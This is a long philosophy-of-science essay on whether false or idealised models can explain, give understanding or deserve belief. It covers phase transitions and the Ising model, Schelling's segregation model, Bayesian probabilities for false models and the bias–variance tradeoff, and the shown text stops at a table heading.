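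The figures also resolve much of the first objection. In a population of 100,000, drift makes almost no difference to the next generation. Over 200,000 generations, however, it would remove most of the variation, and a biologist could not use the Hardy–Weinberg model to explain that loss. Strevens's own example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Two copies cause severe disease, but the gene persists where malaria is common because one copy protects against malaria. Selection alone explains why the gene persists, so a model without drift or mutation is good enough.

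Rice is right that crossing out the false sentences in the model does not leave the true explanation. The weaker claims that the population is merely large and that mating is nearly random appear nowhere in the derivation. Someone has to substitute them for the false ones and check that roughly the same result follows. Strevens makes this sound easier than it is when he describes an idealised model as having one part that contains the difference-makers and another that "is all idealization". He concedes that models of inheritance generally contain no quantity for drift that one could set to zero, so biologists have to remove drift indirectly, by letting the population grow without limit.

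The dispute is harder to settle for models that calculate the best possible trait, such as the best body size given the benefits and drawbacks of growing. Rice says that these models aren't meant to describe how a population reached that trait, and that the trait arises in the model for very different reasons than in nature. He would justify their use by universality, the fact that very different systems can share a pattern of behaviour. Strevens can reply that how a population reached the trait makes no difference if it would have ended up with the same trait anyway. But that reply works only if real populations would reach the same trait from many different starting points, and calculating the best trait doesn't show that they would.

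## The view that some false assumptions cannot be removed

Biologists can replace the infinite population of the Hardy–Weinberg model with a large finite one and calculate the difference. Robert Batterman argues that some explanations in physics don't allow such a replacement. His main examples are phase transitions, such as the boiling of water and the magnetisation of iron.

At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100 °C and turns into steam with about 1,600 times the volume. Thermodynamics, which describes heat and matter without referring to molecules, treats the change in density as a sudden jump. In statistical mechanics, physicists try to derive the same behaviour from the molecules, but the equations don't produce a jump for any finite number of them.

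In statistical mechanics, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The sum of exp(−E/kT) over all possible states is called Z. Physicists calculate the density or the magnetisation from how the logarithm of Z changes with the pressure or the magnetic field. In a simple finite model, Z is a finite sum of smooth positive functions, so its logarithm is also smooth and nothing calculated from it can jump. To model the jumps in phase transitions, physicists therefore take the "thermodynamic limit", in which the number of particles and the volume grow without bound while the density stays fixed. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) recount in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* that the need for this limit was once so unclear that Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a 1937 meeting. They add that the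 argument is not a rigorous theorem, and that some physicists have developed accounts of phase transitions without the limit.

A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but the thermodynamic limit treats the number of molecules as infinite. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that this limit behaves irregularly at certain transitions, so thermodynamics does not reduce to statistical mechanics there. In 2010 he wrote of such cases that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, quotes this line, along with others in which Batterman accepts that the water in a kettle consists of finitely many molecules.

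### The Ising model

The Ising model is a standard simple model of a magnet. It consists of a grid of sites, each with a "spin" s that is either up (+1) or down (−1). Its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − μB Σ sᵢ

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring sites and the second covers all sites. J is positive, so the first term makes the energy lower when neighbours point the same way. The second makes it lower when spins point along the magnetic field B, and μ is the magnetic strength of one spin. Real iron is much more complicated. Its atoms vibrate, their magnetism can point in any direction, and the forces between them reach beyond the nearest neighbour.

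The effect of size is easy to calculate in the extreme case where the temperature is so low that all N spins point the same way. The magnet then has only two states, all up and all down, and its average magnetisation per spin is tanh(Nh), where h is μB/kT and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. At h = 0.001, the average magnetisation per spin is 0.001 for a single spin, 0.1 for a hundred aligned spins, 0.76 for a thousand and almost exactly 1 for ten thousand. Reversing the field reverses the sign, so larger magnets switch over a narrower range of fields. With 10²³ spins the range of h is only about 10⁻²³ wide, but the curve has a jump only if N is infinite.

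In two or more dimensions, something similar happens at every temperature below a critical temperature. Above that temperature, heat disorders the spins so much that the magnetisation disappears when the field is removed.

### Why different materials behave alike

Batterman's other argument concerns what happens close to a critical temperature. If one heats water and steam together in a sealed vessel of the right size, their densities become more alike, and at 647 K the difference vanishes. For carbon dioxide this happens at 304 K. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density is proportional to

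((T_c − T)/T_c)^β

and the exponent β is the same for both fluids. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the difference in density by about 20% in each. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces a graph that E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945, in which measurements of eight fluids fall on a single curve once one divides each fluid's temperatures and densities by their critical values. Many magnets follow the same rule, with magnetisation in place of the difference in density. This agreement is the standard example of universality, and β is one of several "critical exponents".

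Batterman lists these values, among others, from data that the physicist Leo Kadanoff presented in 1971:

| System | Dimensions | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon | 3 | 0.35 |
| Ising model | 3 | 0.315 |
| Ising model | 2 | 0.125 |
| Mean-field theory | any | 0.5 |

Later work puts both the measured exponent for fluids and the Ising model's value at about 0.326. The van der Waals equation is a mean-field theory, which means that it replaces the varying influence of a particle's neighbours with an average. It gets the exponent wrong despite its two corrections to the ideal gas law. The Ising model gets it right with a fixed grid of spins, where an up spin can stand for a small region that contains a molecule and a down spin for an empty one. Close to the critical point, the Ising model is therefore more accurate than the van der Waals equation, even though it looks less like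 a fluid.

Physicists explain universality with the renormalisation group, a method developed by Kadanoff, Michael Fisher, Kenneth Wilson and others. Near its critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets, up to sizes far greater than a molecule. This suggests that molecular details matter little. To check this in the Ising model, physicists group the spins into blocks, say three by three, and give each block a single spin by majority vote. They then work out which forces between blocks would give the same large-scale behaviour, rescale the grid to its original spacing and repeat these steps.

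Some features of the original forces fade with each round of this process. A feature that becomes a third as strong each time has less than 0.2% of its original strength after six rounds. Systems that differ only in such features approach the same "fixed point", a set of forces that another round leaves unchanged, and they have the same critical exponents. They form a universality class. The class depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the ordering, for example whether spins can point in only two directions or in any direction.

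Batterman thinks this explains why different fluids have the same β. A complete molecular account of water would give the right β for water, and another would give it for carbon dioxide, but even a full set of such accounts would not show why the values agree.

### Explaining with a caricature

Batterman and Collin Rice drew a more general conclusion from such cases in 2014. On most accounts, a model explains something because it shares the relevant features with its target, such as the causes at work. According to McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice think that this cannot be the whole answer for some models. In their view, these models are explanatory because of a demonstration that most of the details they get wrong are irrelevant. They call them minimal models, and they go further than Weisberg, whose minimalist models had to be accurate about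 the core causes.

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of flowing liquid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to a simple rule. No liquid is like this, but averaging over many particles reproduces the flow of a liquid through a pipe. The liquid moves fastest in the middle, and its speed drops by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the middle, so halfway to the wall it still moves at 75% of its top speed.

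Batterman and Rice argue that the renormalisation group shows that the automaton and real fluids belong to the same universality class, so their similar behaviour is not a coincidence. The demonstration also identifies what members of the class must have in common: particles that interact only locally, conserved quantities such as momentum, and certain symmetries. Once this has been shown, they say, scientists may give explanations using "minimal models that look nothing like the actual systems".

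This view combines the claim that physicists cannot do without the infinite system with the claim that a model can explain its target without resembling it in detail. The second claim could be true even if every system in the explanation were finite.

### Limits without infinite systems

Norton rejects the first claim. He argues that physicists use the limit of a series of properties, and that this limit need not be a property of any infinite system. He illustrates the difference with solid shapes.

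A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with a half-sphere on each end, has surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. The capsule itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2, so one can safely use the infinite cylinder to describe a very long capsule.

Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ellipsoid that extends a distance a either side of its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3, and its area gets close to π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is again the infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2.

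| a | Capsule, area/volume | Ellipsoid, area/volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Limit of the ratios | 2 | 2.36 |
| Ratio for the infinite cylinder | 2 | 2 |

The mismatch arises because an ellipsoid tapers towards its ends however long it is. As it lengthens, any fixed stretch around the middle becomes more like a cylinder, but most of the ellipsoid lies outside that stretch. Using the infinite cylinder to describe a long ellipsoid would therefore give a ratio of surface area to volume that is 15% too low, while the limit of the ellipsoids' ratios would be almost exactly right.

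Sometimes there is no limiting system. A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. But there is no infinitely large sphere, because it would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and no such points exist.

Infinite physical systems can behave in ways that finite ones do not. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs, all at rest. A finite row stays at rest unless something disturbs it, but Newton's laws allow an infinite row either to stay at rest or to start moving by itself. Each mass moves because the next one along pulls it, and there is no last mass. This motion does not conserve energy. Physicists who work with infinite systems add conditions to exclude such solutions, and they choose those conditions so that the infinite system behaves like a large finite one. Norton infers that the finite systems are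 the standard for judging the infinite one.

He then argues that the renormalisation group works with finite systems. Grouping spins into blocks of nine turns N spins into N/9, which reduces the number of spins only if N is finite. The method also requires the old and new descriptions to have the same Z. This requirement would give no information about an infinite system, because its Z is zero or infinite. The critical exponents come from the behaviour of large finite systems close to the fixed point.

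Norton thinks physicists gain nothing by adding an infinite system, so in his terms the physics needs an approximation but no idealisation. If the infinite system's properties match the limit of the finite systems' properties, physicists learn nothing new from it. If they differ, as with the ellipsoid, physicists should trust the limit and discard the infinite system.

A defender of Batterman can argue that physicists have to find the fixed point to calculate the exponents, and that it represents a state in which correlations extend over infinite distances. Norton answers by comparing the fixed point to the end of a line on which all spheres are arranged by curvature, which decreases as the spheres get larger. One can add a point for zero curvature to complete the line, but that point represents a flat plane, which has no centre and so is not a sphere. The fixed point may likewise complete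 a diagram without representing a real or imagined magnet. This reply seems adequate, since one can specify the fixed point as a set of force strengths and ask how finite systems behave when their forces are close to those strengths.

Batterman also uses the example of water dripping from a tap. Bokulich (2017) explains in *Models and Explanation* that drops of different liquids from taps of different widths have the same shape as they break off. Batterman's explanation treats the liquid as continuous and depends on a singularity that a molecular model doesn't have.

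Norton's comparison of continuous matter to printed grey, which is really a pattern of black and white, suggests a reply. If one keeps dividing a square into smaller black and white squares, no point ever becomes grey and some points keep changing colour forever, so the process does not end in a uniformly grey square. But the average darkness of any fixed patch approaches one half. Similarly, a physicist can use a liquid's average density without imagining a liquid that has no molecules. When the neck of a water drop is a thousandth of a millimetre wide, it is still thousands of molecules across, so the averages should work well until just before the neck breaks.

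### What happens before the limit

Butterfield agrees with much of this but is more sympathetic to the idea that phase transitions are something new. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with, for example, the behaviour of a system's parts, and he calls a theory reducible if one can deduce it from a more basic theory with the help of definitions. He argues that a phase transition can involve both emergence and reduction, which philosophers often treat as incompatible, because physicists deduce the exact jump from statistical mechanics by taking the limit of an infinite system. A weaker form of the same behaviour, a very steep rise, already occurs in finite systems, and he thinks only this weaker form is physically real.

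He traces the mystery to asking only whether a curve is continuous. For the locked spins, the curve is continuous for every finite N but not when N is infinite, which makes the infinite magnet look completely different. But the curve for 10²³ spins differs from the infinite one only in a range of fields too narrow to detect. By Earman's principle, the exact jump is an artefact and the steep rise is genuine. Physicists can still use the infinite model because it is accurate enough and easier to work with. For instance, it has no edges, so they don't have to calculate edge effects.

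This leaves the question of whether a finite system such as a kettle of water ever really boils. Butterfield and Bouatta endorse Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the corresponding infinite limit has one. One can add that the system must be large enough, to exclude cases such as four spins in a square. This condition is vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too.

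The finite size of real systems also has observable effects. As a magnet approaches its critical temperature, the distance over which its spins are correlated grows. When this distance becomes comparable to the size of the magnet, quantities that become infinite in the infinite model instead reach a high but finite peak. Norton quotes Fisher's remark that experiments on small samples show this rounding. In a thin film, the behaviour can change from that of a three-dimensional material to that of a two-dimensional one once the correlations extend across its thickness. The thickness matters only near the critical temperature, and a physicist who believed only in the infinite model would have no reason to expect the change.

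Adding more particles doesn't always bring the model closer to reality. Butterfield points out that a large enough quantity of matter would have a strong gravitational field, which these models leave out. The infinite limit is useful because the results get close to their limiting values at much smaller quantities.

Later work has strengthened the case for treating phase transitions in finite systems. In *Becoming large, becoming infinite*, Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) define what counts as a large finite system and treat a phase transition in it as an "incipient singularity". Palacios argues that the infinite limit is useful but dispensable, because it gives a controllable approximation to finite systems. Together with Norton's and Butterfield's arguments, this work makes it hard to maintain that physicists need the infinite system for phase transitions. They can compare the infinite system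 with large finite ones, as Luo and Chua would ask. But the Ising model represents a fluid poorly however many sites it has, so the claim about resemblance is still open.

### Whether the minimal model does the explaining

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice. First, if the automaton explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the automaton's behaviour equally well, but scientists don't explain simple models by citing messy real systems. Second, belonging to the class is itself a feature that the model and the water share, so the account may be of the kind it was meant to replace. Third, Lange rejects the demand that an explanation show why the shared features are there. An explanation of fluid behaviour that appeals to a symmetry can be complete without saying where the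 symmetry comes from.

McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They are asking why many different fluids flow alike, and the answer is the argument that sorts systems into classes, not the automaton or any particular fluid. Once scientists have this argument, they can use the automaton to learn about water. McKenna thinks they do need to know why the shared features matter before they can explain water's behaviour with the model, because without the argument they can't rule out that the match is a coincidence.

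This answers the first objection but weakens the original claim, which was striking because it said a caricature could explain. McKenna says outright that the minimal model does not do the explaining. The weaker claim is that scientists can rely on a caricature after a separate argument has shown which details are irrelevant. Strevens could accept that, and the renormalisation group is an unusually powerful way to find out which details make no difference.

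Lange's second objection also seems largely right. The automaton and water share features that matter, including local interaction and conserved momentum. Batterman and Rice are more convincing when they say that noticing these features is not enough. Before physicists had the renormalisation group, they knew that magnets and fluids had similar exponents, but they could not have worked out from a list of shared features which ones were responsible.

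### Electron orbits that do not exist

Bokulich argues that models can explain even when they refer to things that don't exist. According to quantum mechanics, the electron in a hydrogen atom does not follow a definite path, so the orbits in Bohr's abandoned model are fictions. Physicists still use classical orbits to explain some quantum phenomena.

In a strong magnetic field, the amount of light that hydrogen absorbs rises and falls in a complicated way as the light's energy changes. Physicists can separate this pattern into regular ripples, much as one can separate a chord into notes. In 1986 Main and colleagues reported that the most prominent ripples correspond to particular closed paths that an electron obeying classical mechanics could follow from the proton and back. A path that takes a time T gives ripples separated by an energy equal to Planck's constant divided by T. For a round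 trip of 4 trillionths of a second, the ripples are about a thousandth of an electronvolt apart.

Bokulich sets three conditions for an explanation of this kind. It must make essential reference to a model. The model must correctly capture how the target would change under different conditions. The orbits do this, because a change in the magnetic field alters their travel times, which can be used to work out how the ripples will move. There must also be a justification for using the model that specifies where and how far people can trust it. For the orbits, this comes from semiclassical mechanics, a set of methods that connects classical paths to approximate solutions of the quantum equations. Bokulich needs these conditions to answer the worry that if one fiction can explain, any fiction can, and she stresses that most fictions fail them.

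Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson objected in 2010 that the explanation contains no classical physics. One can start from quantum mechanics and prove theorems about its approximate solutions. These theorems use some of the mathematics of classical mechanics, but nobody has to interpret that mathematics as the path of an electron. On this view, the orbit is a curve in the calculation.

Belot had made the same objection to Batterman's claim that rainbows need an explanation in terms of light rays, which are also fictions, since light is a wave. Batterman answered that physicists would not know how to set up the equations without thinking of rays meeting a raindrop. This reply is weak, because the wave theory can also describe the shape of a drop and how it bends light. It shows at most that rays help people find the explanation.

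Bokulich has a better answer. She thinks physicists value calculations with classical orbits for the physical insight that comes from interpreting the mathematics as a path. Convenience can't be the only reason, because these calculations are often as hard as the quantum ones.

Samuel Schindler raised the further objection in 2014 that Bokulich credits the orbits with giving more insight than the purely quantum treatment, yet justifies them by their connection to quantum mechanics. She replies that a description can give more insight than the theory that justifies it. Schindler also repeats the complaint that a fictional orbit can't cause anything, so Bokulich can't use causes to rule out explanations that run backwards and needs some other way to do it. Causes are the usual way to rule out such explanations. For example, a falling barometer is usually said not to explain the coming storm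 because it doesn't cause the storm. Bokulich regards this as a problem for every account of explanation without causes, and has proposed a solution.

Accepting the third condition means accepting much of what Belot and Jansson argue. Physicists can trust the orbits because quantum mechanics implies that the spectrum will have ripples h/T apart, where T is the time a classical electron would take to complete the orbit. This is true even though no electron follows that orbit, so the explanation doesn't require a false claim. But removing the orbit from the explanation would lose information, because a physicist who solved the quantum equations on a computer could reproduce every ripple without discovering that each one matches a classical electron's round trip.

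## Whether a false model can give understanding, and whether to believe it

A physicist who matches a ripple in hydrogen's spectrum to a classical electron's round trip learns something about hydrogen, even though no electron makes that trip. Catherine Elgin thinks falsehoods like this can give understanding. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa think the understanding comes from truths, and the falsehoods only make those truths easier to reach.

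Elgin calls a model a "felicitous falsehood" if its inaccuracies help people to see something real. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* she compares models to paint samples. Shoppers ignore a sample card's weight and shape because they want to know about the colour, and a model can likewise draw attention to one feature at the expense of others. Textbooks, for example, draw the Earth's orbit as a long ellipse to illustrate Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. In an accurate drawing 10 centimetres long, the width would be only about a hundredth of a millimetre less than the length, so readers would take the orbit for a circle.

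Elgin's main argument is that full detail can hide a pattern. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, predators multiply when prey are plentiful, until they eat so many that their own numbers fall and the prey recover. Many pairs of species follow this cycle even though they breed and hunt in different ways. A biologist with a complete account of each pair could explain every rise and fall and still miss the pattern they share. She also thinks detail can mislead. People assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so someone who lists every correction to the ideal gas law suggests that the corrections matter, even for a gas so thin that they don't.

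In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik sets out the argument of her 2017 book that idealisation is a permanent part of science. Her reasons are that many causes, often interacting, influence any event, and that human minds are limited and work best with simple patterns. On her account, people understand something when they grasp a causal pattern that it really fits and that bears on what they wanted to know. For example, the ideal gas law explains why the pressure rises in a can of hairspray that heats up in a parked car. Someone who wonders why the car got hot needs a different pattern, which is that sunlight passes through the windows more easily than the infrared radiation from the warm seats does.

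Whether a false assumption is acceptable therefore depends on its purpose. For example, a biologist can assume an infinite population when studying natural selection, but not when studying drift. Potochnik would allow this assumption for studying selection even if drift affected the outcome, as long as drift didn't swamp selection, whereas Strevens allows models to distort only factors that make no difference. Potochnik also sees no need for scientists' models to agree with one another, because people with different questions have reason to distort different things.

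Elgin objects to the emphasis on human limits. She argues that models extend what people can know, just as calculus does, and nobody regards calculus as a crutch for weak minds. In *Models in Scientific Understanding* (2018), she adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in moving fluids or in populations.

It is hard to see why God would need the falsehoods. She could know that the pressure of any sufficiently thin gas is within 1% of nRT/V, which is true of both helium and carbon dioxide and leaves out their molecular details. Elgin's argument about hidden patterns gives a good reason to leave things out, but one can often do that without saying anything false. People resort to falsehoods when the weaker true claim is too hard to find or use, which supports Potochnik's explanation.

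### The reply that the truths do the work

Sullivan and Khalifa propose a three-part test for whether a false assumption contributes only convenience. First, the assumption makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable. Second, people could learn the same things, with more effort, from a version of the model that replaces the assumption with something approximately true. Third, the original model is informative only where it agrees with that more accurate version.

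They apply the test to the assumption that gas molecules don't interact. The more accurate version is the virial equation, which for one mole of gas is

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from interactions between triplets, and so on. All these terms shrink as the volume grows, as the van der Waals corrections do for carbon dioxide. Anyone who works through the equation can see that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that there are none. If the terms had not shrunk, the simpler model would have given people a false idea of the interactions.

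Defenders of falsehood can reply that making something noticeable is itself a contribution to understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that prejudices and illusions can be just as noticeable as truths. They also imagine people who can't see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases until they pretend that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. This story would lead them to a truth, but few philosophers would want to credit it with any value as knowledge. (Khalifa had earlier counted noticeability and ease of calculation as aids to understanding in their own right, in his work with Doyle and Egan, but he now rejects this.)

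Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that their opponents confuse understanding a model with understanding the world. A simple model may be easy to follow without helping us understand the world, since many crackpot theories are easy to follow too. The warning is fair but doesn't quite settle the matter, because a scientist who can't follow a model won't learn much about the world from it.

Potochnik takes scientists' continued use of the ideal gas law as evidence that they want more than truth. But convenience would also explain this, and Sullivan and Khalifa expect scientists to keep some idealisations forever because they are convenient. Her better argument is that false assumptions can be informative. Biologists who use game theory to explain cooperation assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which ignores how genes work. She argues that they thereby communicate that the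 real system of inheritance doesn't disrupt the pattern. But that is a true claim about inheritance, so Sullivan and Khalifa could accept the example.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Potochnik grants that nobody can know that PV = nRT holds in a real balloon, since it doesn't quite hold. But one can know that the balloon approximately fits the pattern, and she thinks scientific knowledge is mostly knowledge of such patterns. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, combines the two positions. He thinks that models are false throughout, even about the factors that matter, but that scientists use them to reach true conclusions about how things would change under different conditions. On this view, nobody has to divide a model into true and false parts, which is often difficult, but people do need some way to tell which conclusions are true.

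### Schelling's model of segregation

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Sullivan and Khalifa describe a version in which two types of actor live on a grid. Each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be its own type, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer are. The actors keep moving until all of them are satisfied, and by then the two types live in separate areas.

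One move can lead to others. An actor stays when three of its eight neighbours (37.5%) are of its own type. If one of those three leaves, only two of the remaining seven (29%) are of its type, so the actor leaves too. Its departure may then lead another actor to leave.

Yet all the actors can be satisfied without segregation. If the two types alternate like the colours on a chessboard, an actor in the middle has four similar neighbours out of eight, one at the edge has two out of five, and one in a corner has one out of three. That is enough for all of them, so nobody moves and the board stays perfectly mixed. But if the actors start in random positions with a tenth of the squares empty, about one in six of the actors away from the edges will want to move, and their moves start the segregation.

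The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation that nobody wants, even without discriminatory laws. So one can't infer from a segregated map alone that the residents wanted to live apart, or that a government forced them to.

Schelling's model doesn't show how any actual city became segregated. Baltimore passed laws between 1910 and 1913 that prohibited integration, whereas Schelling's actors can move freely to any empty square. Even if people in Baltimore also had the preferences in the model, the model gives no estimate of how much those preferences contributed. Currie (2018), in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, objects that Potochnik underestimates the importance of highly particular accounts, and Baltimore is a good example of where they matter. Someone who wants to know why that city is segregated will learn more from the history of its laws and lending than from a pattern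 that many cities might fit.

Researchers have looked for the missing evidence. Sullivan and Khalifa cite work from the early 1990s by William Clark, who used surveys of people's actual preferences instead of a single 30% rule. His results supported the idea that a preference for similar neighbours is one factor in segregation. In 1996 Lawrence Bobo and Camille Zubrinsky also took account of racial prejudice. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that if such studies had traced all segregation to prejudice and racist institutions, nobody would have reason to think that Schelling had found an actual cause. The model by itself shows only that such a preference could cause segregation, which can be true even if it never does.

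Sullivan and Khalifa are right that the evidence about real cities comes from the surveys. But researchers couldn't tell from a list of what people want that mild preferences could segregate a whole city, and Clark described his 1991 study as a test of Schelling's model. The false model helped researchers decide what to measure, which Elgin counts among the main uses of models. Sullivan and Khalifa's view allows this, since they deny only that falsehoods gain value as knowledge from the understanding they provide.

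### Giving probability to a false model

People can learn from Schelling's model without believing that anyone lives on a grid. Statisticians seem to face a harder problem, because many assign probabilities to models they know to be false. In Bayesian statistics, a probability represents how strongly someone believes a hypothesis, and new evidence changes it according to a fixed rule.

Suppose a statistician considers two hypotheses about a bent coin. On the first, its chance of landing heads is 0.4 on every toss, and on the second it is 0.8. She starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. The coin lands heads twice, which has a probability of 0.16 on the first hypothesis and 0.64 on the second. This evidence favours the second by four to one, so she now gives it a probability of 80%. But she never believed that the chance was exactly 0.4 or 0.8, or that the tosses were perfectly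 independent, so if that probability is her confidence that the hypothesis is true, it should be about zero.

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, presents this as a conflict between three claims, following his book with Stephan Hartmann:

- A positive probability for a hypothesis is a degree of belief that it is true.
- The hypothesis is one of several rivals within a statistical model.
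- The model is a strong idealisation that is probably or certainly false.

One might try to avoid the problem by adding the hypothesis that all the others are wrong. Sprenger replies that this hypothesis would receive nearly all the probability, and the statistician could no longer rank the hypotheses she wanted to compare. He gives up the first claim instead. On his reading, 80% is how confident she would be in the 0.8 hypothesis if she supposed that one of the two hypotheses was exactly right. How far to rely on the model in practice is a separate judgement, of the same kind an engineer has to make before firing a cannonball whose path was calculated without air resistance.

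In *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, Dethier (2023) objects that Sprenger treats two kinds of supposition as one. A standard example shows the difference. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, perhaps nobody would have. Sprenger begins with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea of adding a hypothesis to what one already believes. But the statistician already believes that her hypotheses are false, so Sprenger lets the supposition overrule her other beliefs, which is closer to imagining a different world. Dethier disputes Sprenger's explanation of why the statistician should adopt the model's figures of 0.16 and 0.64, but this doesn't show that she has to read the 80% as belief that a hypothesis is true.

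In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), Olav Vassend discusses another reading, in which the probability is her confidence that a hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others she is considering. He argues that this is equivalent to reasoning from a false supposition. In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), Niiniluoto thinks Vassend is basically right about this but that the technical details need correcting.

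"Closest" requires a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose the bent coin lands heads 605 times in 1,000 tosses. The statistician's calculation now favours 0.4 over 0.8 by about two million to one, although 0.605 is slightly nearer to 0.8. The calculation compares how probable each hypothesis made the results, and 0.8 makes 395 tails extremely improbable. Both hypotheses are poor, but she would be almost certain of 0.4 if she forgot that she had only assumed one of the two was right.

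For many purposes, it is more useful to ask how likely the model is to be accurate enough. With the coin, the statistician can be nearly certain that 0.4 is better than 0.8 and also nearly certain that 0.4 is wrong by more than 0.05. The claim that there is no air resistance has a probability of zero, but the claim that v = gt is within 10% of a falling body's speed for the first second may have a probability near one. Someone who needs 1% accuracy should give the same model a lower probability of being good enough. Vassend likewise argues, in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, that on both of his readings the probabilities a person should have depend partly on practical purposes.

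### Useful models and correct ones

A similar dispute took place among self-described rationalist bloggers around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Brian Lui argued in a series of posts that useful models are better than correct ones. Jacob Falkovich's reply, *Don't Believe Wrong Things* (2018), reproduces some of Lui's examples. Lui preferred Bohr's model of the atom over Schrödinger's more accurate one, a diet of filling foods over counting calories, and even a flat Earth over a round one.

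Falkovich answers that a model is correct or incorrect only in relation to a question. Over a kilometre, the Earth's surface drops about 8 centimetres below a flat plane, which hardly matters to someone building a house. Over 100 kilometres it drops nearly 800 metres, and a sailor asking whether he can get home by always heading west needs a spherical model. That model is also wrong, since the Earth bulges at the equator. Falkovich calls a model true when its predictions match observations, and useful when the predictions are also easy to make and check.

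This answers Lui partly by redefining "true". By Falkovich's standard, Bohr's model of the atom is true for any question it answers correctly, even though its orbits don't exist. It would be clearer to call the model accurate on those questions and false about the orbits. Lui is then right that a less accurate model can be better for a particular purpose, but calling it better means little unless the purpose is stated.

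Falkovich is more persuasive about belief. In reply to a commenter who suggested that it might be rational to hold a false religious belief for its social benefits, he argues that doing so damages the judgement needed to tell whether adopting the next false belief is worthwhile. He recommends using false frameworks while keeping them separate from one's other beliefs, as physicists do when they use v = gt for a short drop without concluding that parachutes don't work.

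David Chapman, on his website Meaningness, questions whether people can always say how wrong a model is. He accepts that "approximately true" has a clear meaning for something like an amplifier. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by ten but can't produce more than 10 volts. The rule "output is ten times input" works well for an input of half a volt but fails at 2 volts, where it predicts 20 volts and the amplifier produces at most 10. An engineer can measure the error and state the range in which it stays small.

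A stretch of DNA, by contrast, can be "sort of" a gene, but it can't be a gene to within 5%. Chapman thinks most knowledge outside physics and engineering is like this. It usually works, but nobody can list all the conditions it depends on, so people have to find out when and why a model works instead of relying on an error limit.

Chapman's point is a problem for Sullivan and Khalifa, who use "approximately true" in two ways. For gases, they mean an equation that physicists can make as precise as they like, but for segregation they mean a causal model researchers inferred from reliable data by accepted statistical methods. That may be good evidence, but it doesn't come with the same kind of error limit. The probability that a model is accurate enough also depends on such a limit. One can estimate this probability for v = gt, but not for Schelling's grid until someone decides which features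 of a city the grid should match, and how closely.

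## When a simpler model predicts better than a truer one

The formula v = gt contains one constant, g, which physicists have measured very precisely. Most models contain constants that researchers have to estimate from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than leaving out a detail does. A model that omits a real effect therefore sometimes predicts better than one that includes it.

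Statisticians call these constants parameters, and they split the error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

If a study were repeated many times with fresh data, and the same kind of model fitted each time, bias would be the gap between the average prediction and the true average outcome. Variance measures how widely the predictions would scatter around that average. Noise is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if the modeller knew every parameter exactly. The terms simply add because the scatter and the noise are independent and both average to zero, so the cross terms in the square cancel.

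A truer form of model usually has less bias, but it also tends to have more parameters, and so more variance.

### When to leave out a real effect

Suppose an outcome y depends on some factor x according to

y = a + βx + noise,

where x is the factor's distance from its average in the data and β is the size of its effect. Someone who fits this equation by least squares will estimate a as the average of y, whether or not she includes the term βx. The choice between the two models therefore affects only the error that comes from β.

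If she keeps the effect, she uses an estimate b that is right on average but varies from sample to sample. This adds x²Var(b) to the expected squared error of a prediction, where Var(b) is the variance of the estimate. If she drops the effect, her prediction is off by βx every time, which adds β²x². Dropping it gives better predictions whenever

β² < Var(b).

The same rule holds for equations with several factors, even if the factors are correlated.

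For example, suppose a farmer puts a new fertiliser on ten plots of wheat and leaves ten others untreated. The fertiliser really adds 0.2 tonnes per hectare, but yields vary between plots with a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes. The estimated effect then has a variance of 0.072, which is larger than the squared effect of 0.04. The farmer should therefore ignore the fertiliser and predict the yield of another fertilised plot from the average of all 20 plots, not just the ten fertilised ones. This prediction is 0.1 tonnes too low on average, but its expected squared error is smaller. The table gives this error for each method, excluding the plot-to-plot variance of 0.36 that affects both.

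| Plots in each group | One average for all plots (bias² + variance) | Separate averages (variance only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
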